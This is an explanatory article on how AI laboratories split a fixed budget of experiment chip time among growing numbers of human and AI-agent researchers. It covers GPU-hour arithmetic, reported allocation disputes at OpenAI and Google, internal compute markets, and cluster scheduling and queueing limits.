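# Splitting a fixed experiment compute budget among many parallel AI researchers

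## The problem: more researchers, the same chips

Experiment compute is the chip time an AI laboratory spends testing research ideas, as distinct from training the models it releases or serving them to users. Machine learning researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to a model will help, so they have to test it. Each test occupies one or more specialised processors, usually GPUs (graphics processing units), for a period measured in hours. The unit of experiment compute is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has a fixed number of GPU-hours to hand out each week, however many people want them.

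Skilled people have been scarce too. An automated researcher, meaning an AI agent that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments, eases that shortage but doesn't add chips. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, defines automation more broadly, as any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development (R&D). That definition would include a coding assistant, which would not compete with its user for chips to run experiments on.

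### The arithmetic

Let B be the total budget in GPU-hours, N the number of researchers, n the number of ideas they test and c the compute spent on each idea. Then

c = B/n

If the laboratory divides its chips unevenly, c is the average compute per experiment. Suppose each researcher tests k ideas a week, so that n = kN and c = B/(kN). With B fixed, increasing N requires reducing c (smaller experiments) or k (fewer experiments per researcher). If the researchers reduce neither, they submit more work than the chips can run and a queue forms.

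Take a budget of 10,000 GPU-hours a week, which is about sixty chips running day and night.

| Researchers | GPU-hours each per week | Largest model each can train with that share | Wait between experiments if each needs 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about 2.7 billion parameters | 1 week |
| 100 | 100 | about 860 million parameters | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 270 million parameters | 100 weeks |

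The limit is most severe in the last column, where each experiment takes 1,000 GPU-hours and the chips can run only ten a week, whether ten researchers are waiting or a thousand. If a thousand researchers each submit one idea a week, the backlog grows by 990 ideas a week.

The model sizes in the third column are rough and rest on two rules of thumb. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or word fragment, and a sensible training run uses about twenty tokens per parameter. A model with P parameters therefore takes about 120P² operations to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to GPU-hours by dividing by the chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice (utilisation), and the 3,600 seconds in an hour. With their peak speed of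 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and a utilisation of 25 percent, the middle of the range they assume for ordinary training, one GPU-hour provides about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Since the compute an experiment needs rises with the square of model size, a hundredfold increase in researchers shrinks each one's model only tenfold. Whether that is tolerable depends on fidelity, the correlation between an experiment's result and an idea's true value at the scale that matters. If results from a 270-million-parameter model perfectly predicted those from a very large one, dividing the budget a thousand ways would do no harm.

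### What counts as an experiment

An experiment can be a training run, a fine-tune, an ablation or an evaluation. In a training run, a researcher starts from a model with random parameters and adjusts them over a large body of text. A fine-tune continues the training of an existing model on a much smaller and more specific set of data. In an ablation, the researcher removes or alters one component, trains again, and compares the result with an otherwise identical run. An ablation therefore needs at least two runs, and more if the researcher repeats them to average out chance. In an evaluation, the researcher gives a finished model a set of test problems and scores the answers, without any further training.

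By the same rules of thumb, their compute needs differ enormously. Scoring a one-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens of test text takes one chip a minute or two, or several minutes if the chip is poorly used. (Tests in which a model works at a long task for hours take far more compute.) Training a 100-million-parameter model from scratch takes a little over one GPU-hour, a one-billion-parameter model about 135, and a ten-billion-parameter model about 13,500, which is already more than the whole weekly budget in the example. Fine-tuning that last model on 100 million tokens would take about seven GPU-hours. At the top of the scale is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing and spending in the industry, estimates that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That is 86 million GPU-hours at the low ends of both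 ranges and nearly 400 million at the high ends, about eight orders of magnitude more than the 100-million-parameter run.

A proxy run is a small training run used to predict results at large scale. A near-frontier run is an experiment close in size to the largest models being trained. The two strain different resources. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies, reports that coding time usually limits small experiments, though the interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint overall. One added that fine-tuning uses so little compute that talent is the scarcer input there. Cheap automated researchers should therefore increase the number of small experiments first, then put pressure on chips when they want to check their findings at a larger size.

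A final training run produces the model that the company releases, whereas an experiment produces information, and the company usually throws away the model trained in it. Engineers also tune a final run to keep the hardware busy for months, while experiments lose chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

### How much of the budget goes on experiments

Laboratories seldom disclose how they divide their chips. The best-known breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. The Information and The New York Times, drawing on documents shown to investors, put that spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models) and $1 billion for research, with the research figure amortised over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute incurred in 2024. It then added training and research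 together to get $5 billion of R&D compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them.

It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the cluster size by the length of the run and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the others, it estimated the number of operations and converted that to dollars. These estimates ranged widely, from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4o and from 1 to 30 percent of the base model's compute for the reasoning models. The final runs came to roughly $500 million, which Denain and Wu later put at 9.6 percent of R&D spending. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

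The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The two-year amortisation is a guess, but it has little effect on the result. Without the doubling, R&D compute falls to $4 billion and the share of final runs rises to 12 percent. The cost of GPT-4.5 is the least certain figure. Taking the high end of all three inputs at once gives about $1.2 billion, which is unlikely and still under a quarter of the total. It is therefore safe to say that most R&D compute went to something other than final runs, but the nine-tenths estimate is less certain. The remainder also includes the generation of synthetic training data, which doesn't test ideas, so $4.5 billion is a ceiling on OpenAI's experiment compute.

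Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. They warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the experiments' share of spending overstates their share of calculation. This matters less when compute is counted in GPU-hours, because a chip reserved by one researcher is unavailable to others even when it sits idle.

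### Thirty thousand agents

How to split a fixed compute budget was a fairly academic question while laboratories employed researchers by the hundred. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed that the question now arises at a much larger scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* both report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. In a separate count, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees by the same month.

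These 30,000 agents are not automated researchers in the full sense. Many were presumably writing or checking ordinary software, which needs few chips beyond those the agents themselves run on. Mint also reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, meaning it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised, and that it was fully autonomous in none of the work measured. Still, the number allows a rough estimate of compute per agent. OpenAI's $4.5 billion of 2024, at $2 per GPU-hour, would buy about 43 million GPU-hours a week. Split among 30,000 agents, that is about 1,400 each, enough for every agent to train a three-billion-parameter model weekly. The same pool would cover about four runs the size of GPT-4o at the low end of Epoch's range, and less than one at the high end. The comparison mixes two companies and two years, so only the orders of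 magnitude are meaningful. A laboratory of that kind can give every agent many small experiments, but it can give almost no agent a large one.

### The agents' own draw on the chips

Human researchers do not run on GPUs. Agents do, and unless the laboratory keeps separate hardware for them, their inference comes out of the pool they are supposed to be experimenting with. If each agent uses a GPU-hours a week just to operate, the identity becomes

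c = (B − aN)/n

Suppose that one chip can serve twenty agents at once, a figure chosen only for illustration. An agent working around the clock then uses 8.4 GPU-hours a week. In the example budget of 10,000 GPU-hours, ten agents use 84 and a hundred use 840, which leaves most of the budget for experiments. A thousand agents use 8,400, leaving each agent 1.6 GPU-hours for experiments instead of ten. At about 1,190 agents, nothing is left for experiments. If a chip could serve two hundred agents, the limit would be about 11,900, so it depends heavily on how much compute each agent needs to run.

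Few public figures on this exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a news report on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), mentions one research task on which agents worked for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute. That is $22.50 per agent-hour, enough to rent about eleven H100s at $2 an hour each. This figure is a poor guide to a, however, because it may cover the experiments as well as the agents' own inference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the automation of AI research, predicts that a leading company will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run its AIs and 35 percent for the experiments they conduct. In those proportions, the agents' overhead would be noticeable but far from ruinous.

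### Budgets that grow

B is fixed only in the short run. Within a given week, a laboratory can't add chips, so a manager who wants more for experiments must take them from a final run or from paying users. Over a year, the company can buy or rent more. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

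Growth like this only delays the squeeze on compute per agent. If the budget triples in a year while the number of agents rises tenfold, each agent still gets 70 percent less compute. Copying an agent takes moments if there is a chip to run it on, while building a data centre takes many months. Assuming a fixed B is right for decisions made over weeks but would be a mistake in a five-year plan.

### More researchers, faster researchers, better researchers

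"More research labour" can mean three things, which affect the identity differently. Forethought's interviewers combined two of them when they asked their subjects to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, which they called a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. They also stipulated enough extra compute to run the copies, which sets aside the overhead just described. Having more copies raises N, while faster thinking raises k, because a researcher who codes and analyses faster is ready for the next experiment sooner. Both changes raise n and lower c, but they don't shorten a run that needs five days on its chips.

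Adding researchers is not equivalent to speeding up the existing ones. One fast researcher can look at the first result before designing the second experiment. Thirty researchers who all start on Monday cannot learn from one another's results until the runs finish, and several may test the same thing. The parallelization penalty is the loss when many researchers work at once instead of fewer working in sequence. For this reason, Redwood Research frames its estimates in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* in terms of "serial labor acceleration", roughly the same staff working faster. It guesses that a fivefold serial labor acceleration would double the overall pace of AI progress, but that guess would not apply to a company that hired five times as many people.

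Better researchers can get more out of the same ten slots without changing c, because they have more research taste, the skill of judging which ideas deserve an experiment before any is run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input to production can replace another, in this case how easily labour of any kind can replace chips. If it is low, the thousandth researcher in the example adds almost nothing unless the supply of chips grows too.

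When more researchers share a fixed compute budget, their experiments must be smaller. Each idea is an arm, an option researchers can test repeatedly with noisy results. The name comes from the levers of slot machines. An experiment's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real effect. At ten GPU-hours an idea, power may be low, especially for the improvements of a percent or so that make up much of the work. A thousand such tests will always produce a best-looking result, but on average that result overstates the idea's true value because good luck helped put it on top. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

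## How laboratories ration chips among research projects

Laboratories give some projects far more than the average compute per experiment and others nothing. Most of what outsiders know about how they choose concerns OpenAI and Google, and much of it comes from people who lost disputes over compute or have since left the companies.

### OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that the company's senior leaders split its chips between research and products. He said the chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research portion among projects, and that other staff move chips from finished projects to ones that need them.

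Some of the people involved have changed since then. CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*, a profile from September 2026, reports that Brockman now oversees both the products and the computing infrastructure. He is therefore in charge of the chips and of one of the two sides competing for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, reports that Uday Ruddarraju, who used to run infrastructure at xAI, now leads the compute and data centre units. Neither report indicates that the procedure has changed.

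The split between research and products can shift at short notice. When OpenAI's image generator went viral in March 2025, OpenAI didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes Brockman saying that OpenAI took compute from research to keep the product running, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". The experiment budget B fell even though OpenAI had as many chips as before.

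Research staff at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report that draws on ten current and former employees. Two years earlier, OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask between reviews for "flex" compute, or GPU capacity beyond their budget, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

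People close to the company told The Irish Times that executives often turned down researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little compute to validate their ideas. Giving a project too little compute can be worse than giving it none. If twenty projects each need 1,000 GPU-hours to produce a usable result and share 10,000 equally, each gets 500 and none succeeds. Giving ten of them the full 1,000 would produce ten results.

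The best-documented refusal involves Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that OpenAI's leadership rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising. The decision therefore rested on a senior scientist's judgement about an idea that hadn't yet been tested at large scale.

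Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the claim that the company was neglecting long-term work. He said that foundational research still received most of the company's compute and included "hundreds of bottom-up projects". He gave no breakdown, and his account and the complaints could both be true if most of that research concerns language models. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company considers its core language models the right architecture to bet on.

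When a laboratory refuses a project, other work soon takes up the chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a clear example from August 2026, when the company imposed security restrictions on work with its new model, Astra. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent and offset about 85 percent of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready, so approving a project means giving up the best other experiment that could have used its chips.

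### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

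The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Those readings differ by up to a factor of twenty in the first year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on schedule. The promise covered only the compute secured by July 2023, so if the company's stock of chips then tripled, the promised 20 percent would be less than 7 percent of the new stock. A promise of 20 percent of the GPU-hours used each quarter would have been much easier to check.

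Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. However, Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it had worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted with the board to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's allocation.

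There is strong evidence that this safety team lost out on compute, but weaker evidence that it lost out because it worked on safety. OpenAI's executives later refused compute to Tworek too, and the staff who worked on video and image generation felt under-resourced. The simpler explanation may be that none of these groups was improving the main language models. A safety team would lose out under either explanation, since much of its work will never make the next model score higher.

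### Google

Until 2023, Google had two AI laboratories. DeepMind, in London, was more top-down, while researchers at Google Brain chose their own projects with minimal supervision. Brain gave each researcher credits to spend in an internal market where the price of chips moved with demand, according to *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Anna Goldie, a former researcher, recalled that some colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. This let a group combine many small allowances to run a large experiment.

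Google merged the two laboratories in 2023 to catch up with its competitors, and access to chips now depends much more on company priorities, especially the Gemini models. Andrew Dai, another former researcher, said that a pool for individual researchers still exists but shrinks when Google is training a large model. Researchers who want more chips than the pool offers tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

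Dai noticed in 2025 that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game, and he wanted to build models that understood images better. After talking to colleagues, he concluded that he wouldn't get enough compute, so he left and founded a company, Elorian, to build them. His project may never have appeared in any record of refusals. Other researchers stay and change subject. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that some people at the top laboratories work on language models because those who don't may get no chips.

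Seniority helps researchers get chips less than one might expect. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* credits the AI researcher Oren Etzioni with the view that managerial seniority determines who gets compute at Google, but the Bloomberg report it cites contains no such statement. He told Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors", referring to Google's own AI chips. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of the field, but Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, though the timing alone doesn't prove that compute was the reason.

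Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities and balancing the needs of customers and users against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. This doesn't really contradict the former employees, because DeepMind as a whole can be well supplied while an individual researcher gets very little. But Dai and Goldie both run startups and have an interest in presenting large companies as bad places to do research, and people who got all the chips they wanted have less reason to talk to a reporter.

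Research projects also compete with paying customers for chips. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*, which draws on CNBC reporting, says that Google's cloud business grew 82 percent in a quarter by renting out the same chips that some of its researchers couldn't get. *Gemini Is Cooked But GCP Is Cooking*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives poor compute allocation as one reason the firm no longer counts DeepMind among the frontier laboratories. This is an analyst's opinion, given without a record of who allocated what.

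### What OpenAI has disclosed about agents

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, $600 would rent 300 GPU-hours, enough to train two one-billion-parameter models. The true chip cost is presumably lower, because customer prices normally include a margin, but agents now use a sizeable amount of compute even before they run any experiments.

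The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its available compute grew significantly over the same period, so the agents may not account for all of the increase. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

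OpenAI does not explain how it handles an agent's request for chips. Presumably the agent draws on the allowance of the researcher who launched it. Any prediction of what would happen if thousands of agents submitted their own requests is an inference from how the existing rules work for people.

### Central ranking

Under central ranking, leaders order the proposed projects by expected value and hand out chips from the top of the list until none are left. Both companies now work roughly this way. It is the easiest way to assemble enough compute for a near-frontier run, but it favors projects whose value senior people can already see over those they doubt. If they wrongly reject a project, the mistake is hard to correct, because an experiment that never runs produces no result that could change anyone's mind.

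Ranking also takes time. If a leader spends fifteen minutes on each request, 300 researchers who each apply once a quarter take up 75 hours of that leader's time per quarter, which is manageable. If 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic counted on its internal platform in August, each applied once a week, the reviews would take 7,500 hours a week, the full working time of nearly 190 people. Most of that effort would be wasted, because a ten-GPU-hour experiment costs about $20 at the same rental price, less than fifteen minutes of a senior scientist's time costs.

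Leaders could rank only large requests or whole research programmes and leave the rest to someone else, or they could have a model do the ranking. A model can read 30,000 proposals, but if the same model wrote them, it will probably miss the same flaws it missed when writing them. It would also have to choose among many near-duplicates.

### Equal shares

Dividing the budget equally requires no reviewers. Each researcher gets B/N GPU-hours and can spend them on an idea that nobody else believes in. Google's pool for individual researchers may be the nearest current example, although Bloomberg's report doesn't specify how Google divides it. Equal division favours ideas that take little compute to test, and it doesn't fund any idea that needs more than one share, however promising.

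It is hard to decide who counts as a researcher when employees run agents. Suppose one employee runs a single agent and a colleague runs nine. If the laboratory gives every agent the same share, the colleague gets 90 percent of the chips, so the first employee has a reason to launch more agents. Copying an agent is easy, so employees would keep adding them until each share was too small to be useful or the agents' inference had used up the budget. Giving each employee an equal share removes that incentive, because an employee would have the same allowance with one agent as with fifty.

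### Internal prices

In *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025) describe one way to set prices inside a company. They designed the system for Google's general computing clusters and first presented it in 2009, so it isn't necessarily the one Google Brain used. Users bid for quotas, which are bundles of computing resources for long-term use, and a simulated clock auction sets the price. In a clock auction, the operator announces a price, bidders say how much they want, and the operator raises the price until requests no longer exceed supply. The operator can also set a reserve price, below which it won't sell.

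With 10,000 GPU-hours for sale and three teams bidding, an auction might go like this:

| Price in credits per GPU-hour | Team A wants | Team B wants | Team C wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| 1.5 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The auction stops at 2 credits, and every team pays that price. Each team decides which of its experiments are worth the price, using knowledge that a committee would struggle to collect, so no executive has to compare the three projects. Stokely and colleagues auctioned long-term quotas rather than slots for immediate use, so that users had time to redesign their jobs in response to prices.

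Pricing chip time in credits encourages teams to use less of it and to be flexible about when they run jobs. It works badly for research that mostly benefits people outside the team, because a safety team spends its own credits on experiments even when the whole company gains from the results. Someone also has to decide how many credits each team starts with, so people still argue over priorities, but at an earlier stage.

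Software can bid without tiring, so a market would cope with thousands of agents better than a committee would. But it can't create chips. Suppose each of N agents receives m credits a week and spends them all. The average price is then

p = mN/B

and each agent can buy, on average, m/p = B/N GPU-hours, exactly its equal share. With 200 credits each, a hundred agents face a price of 2 and get 100 GPU-hours apiece. A thousand agents face a price of 20 and get ten. What the market adds is the freedom to trade. An agent whose experiment needs 1,000 GPU-hours can save for a hundred weeks, or a hundred agents can pool their credits and run one such experiment this week. The bargain that Goldie's colleagues found in their teammates' sleeping hours would mostly disappear, since agents don't sleep.

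A human researcher who overpays has less left for the next idea, but an agent that exists only for one task will bid everything it has unless its instructions give it a reason to save. Prices would then carry much less information about which experiments are worth running.

### Discretionary reserves

A laboratory that commits all its chips at the start of a quarter has none left for ideas that come up later. OpenAI's flex compute was a reserve for such cases. A reserve lets a laboratory act quickly on a surprising result, but it favours people who can reach whoever controls it, as the Superalignment team found after Sutskever stopped taking part. It also favours people who can credibly threaten to leave. Goldie told the Los Angeles Times that Google offered her more computing power to stay. She left, and says her startup has since obtained about as much as Google offered.

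A reserve is useful only if few researchers ask for it at once. A laboratory that holds back 10 percent of a 10,000-hour weekly budget has 1,000 GPU-hours in reserve. If a thousand agents each asked for ten extra hours, they would request ten times that amount, possibly within minutes of the week starting. Under a first-come rule, the fastest agents would get the chips, and speed has little to do with the quality of an idea. The laboratory could let only humans apply, but then a hundred employees with ten agents each would have to decide which of their agents' requests to pass on, which repeats central ranking on a smaller scale.

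## Waiting for large runs

A researcher's chip allowance doesn't reserve particular chips for particular hours. On a shared cluster, researchers submit each experiment as a job, stating how many chips it needs and usually how long it may run. A program called a scheduler queues the jobs and starts each one when enough chips are free. A job that needs one chip is easy to start, but a run that needs a thousand at once either waits a long time or delays or interrupts other people's jobs.

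### How a job gets its chips

Managers set the priorities, and the scheduler applies them to each job. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta with about 24,000 GPUs between them. Each group of users has a maximum number of GPUs. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, ranks the waiting jobs by several factors, including the project's allocation and how long the job has waited.

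*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's Philly cluster, which used fair shares. Each product group had a quota, and the scheduler lent unused GPUs to groups that had more work than their quota covered. Once 90 percent of all GPUs were busy, the scheduler could stop jobs that were already running to restore the shares.

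In a large training run, each chip does part of every step and then exchanges results with the others, so one missing chip holds up the rest. The scheduler therefore has to start all of them together, which engineers call gang scheduling.

Suppose a cluster has 100 GPUs, each running a ten-hour job, and these jobs will end at evenly spaced times over the next ten hours. Someone submits a run that needs all 100 GPUs. If the scheduler gives each freed GPU to the next small job in the queue, all 100 will never be free at once, so the large run will never start. If it holds every freed GPU instead, the run starts after ten hours. By then the average GPU has been idle for five hours, wasting 500 GPU-hours, or half the cluster's capacity over that time.

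Both problems occur in practice. *Kant* (2025), which describes a scheduler for large AI clusters, compares several queueing rules. Under strict first-come, first-served order, a large job that couldn't start blocked everything behind it. When smaller jobs could go ahead, the cluster was busier, but jobs needing 1,024 or 2,048 GPUs waited significantly longer. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) reports a simulation, based on real job records, in which the scheduler received notice at 18:00 of a large run arriving at 22:00. Reserving more than 1,200 servers for that run cut the share of servers running jobs from 90 percent to below 50 percent.

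As a compromise, Philly's scheduler held freed GPUs for two or three minutes, released them if it hadn't collected enough, and tried again two minutes later. After several failures, it accepted GPUs scattered over more servers. That shortened the wait but slowed the run, because GPUs in different servers exchange data more slowly. 16-GPU jobs kept their GPUs busy 44 percent of the time on two servers and 29 percent on eight.

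### Filling the gaps

Backfilling means running short jobs on the held chips that will finish before the large run starts. In the example, two-hour jobs could use 400 of the 500 idle GPU-hours, while ten-hour jobs couldn't use any. A laboratory with many short experiments in its queue therefore wastes much less compute when it prepares for a large run.

The scheduler needs estimates of how long jobs will take, and the ones it gets are poor. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) studied ten days of work on a university cluster in autumn 2024. Only about a fifth of the requested durations were within a factor of two of the actual running time, and a third of the jobs hit their time limit. Slurm's start-time forecasts are too pessimistic because they assume every queued job will run to its limit (*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, 2026).

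Better estimates would help only up to a point, since researchers often can't know in advance when they will want to stop a run. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) followed a medical language-model project on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5 percent of GPU time. The team commonly set a high limit, watched the training curves and stopped a run when it had converged or was no longer worth continuing.

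### Stopping other jobs

Preemption means stopping running jobs to make room for a more important one. A stopped job can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. If every job in the example saves a checkpoint hourly, clearing all 100 chips makes each job repeat about half an hour of work. The total is 50 GPU-hours, a tenth of what would be lost by waiting for the chips to come free without backfilling. The owners of the stopped jobs also have to wait until the large run ends.

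At Meta, large jobs usually had high priority and started quickly by preempting small ones. The scheduler could stop a job only after it had run for at least two hours. Large runs fail often because a fault in any one chip can halt the whole run. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs with 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures. Each restart can displace other people's work again. One 1,024-GPU job restarted 35 times and caused 548 preemptions.

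Giving some jobs priority makes others wait longer. In a test on speech-recognition and summarisation jobs, *Evaluating Kubernetes Performance for GenAI Inference* (2026) found that prioritising large jobs cut their queueing time by nearly half but lengthened delays for medium ones.

### How many researchers fill a cluster

No scheduling rule can finish more experiments than the chips have time for. *The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models* (Denning and Buzen, 1978) derives the consequences of this limit for people using terminals on a shared computer. Each user thinks, sends a request, waits for the response and then thinks again. Researchers who share a cluster follow the same cycle, with experiments in place of requests.

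Let Z be the time a researcher spends preparing an experiment, and R the time from submitting it to getting the result. Each researcher then completes one experiment every Z + R hours, and N researchers complete N/(Z + R) an hour between them. If the cluster can finish at most X experiments an hour, then N/(Z + R) can't exceed X, and so

R ≥ N/X − Z

R also can't be shorter than the experiment's own running time, S. The two limits meet at the saturation point,

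N* = X(S + Z)

With more than N* researchers, some of them must be queueing.

If every experiment runs for ten hours, a cluster with 100 slots, each with enough chips for one experiment, can finish ten experiments an hour, so X = 10. For researchers who need ten hours to prepare each experiment, Z = 10 and the saturation point is 10 × (10 + 10) = 200 researchers. For automated researchers that need only six minutes, Z = 0.1 and the saturation point is 10 × (10 + 0.1) = 101, so about half as many researchers fill the same cluster.

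| Researchers | Minimum average wait if preparation takes 10 hours | Minimum average wait if preparation takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none |
| 200 | none | about 10 hours |
| 500 | 30 hours | about 40 hours |
| 1,000 | 80 hours | about 90 hours |

The waits exclude the ten hours of the run itself. With 100 researchers, cutting preparation from ten hours to six minutes nearly doubles the cluster's output, from 5 experiments an hour to 9.9. With 1,000 researchers, the cluster finishes ten experiments an hour either way, so each researcher still gets a result every 100 hours and spends the time saved on preparation waiting in the queue.

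These waits are minimums. Queues also form below the saturation point, because researchers don't space out their submissions evenly. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) examined two weeks of records from Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, and found that bursts of jobs accounted for most of the long waits. The formula also assumes that each researcher has only one experiment in progress. An agent that keeps five in progress adds about as much to the queue as five researchers.

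A large run worsens all of this by lowering X. If one takes 80 of the 100 slots for a month, the rest of the cluster finishes two experiments an hour, and the saturation point for the fast researchers falls from 101 to about 20. If all 1,000 researchers kept submitting, the average wait would approach 490 hours, or nearly three weeks.

### Who waits in practice

Several organisations have published traces, which are logs of what ran on their clusters and when. None comes from the current work of a frontier laboratory, and the older ones are mainly of historical interest. The Philly trace covers 96,260 jobs from the last months of 2017, before large language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) analyses a six-month trace from 2023 from Acme, Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre, which includes the 2,416-GPU Kalos cluster. The Meta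 trace covers four million jobs over eleven months.

| Cluster and period | Small jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Kalos, March to August 2023 | Evaluations: 92.9% of jobs, 0.8% of GPU time | Pretraining: 3.2% of jobs, 94.0% of GPU time |
| Meta's larger cluster, 2023–24 | Up to one server (8 GPUs): over 90% of jobs, under 10% of GPU time | 256 GPUs or more: over 66% of GPU time |
| SAKURAONE, December 2024 to March 2025 | One server (8 GPUs): 76.9% of jobs, 1.8% of GPU time | 17 servers or more: 3.3% of jobs, 73.3% of GPU time |

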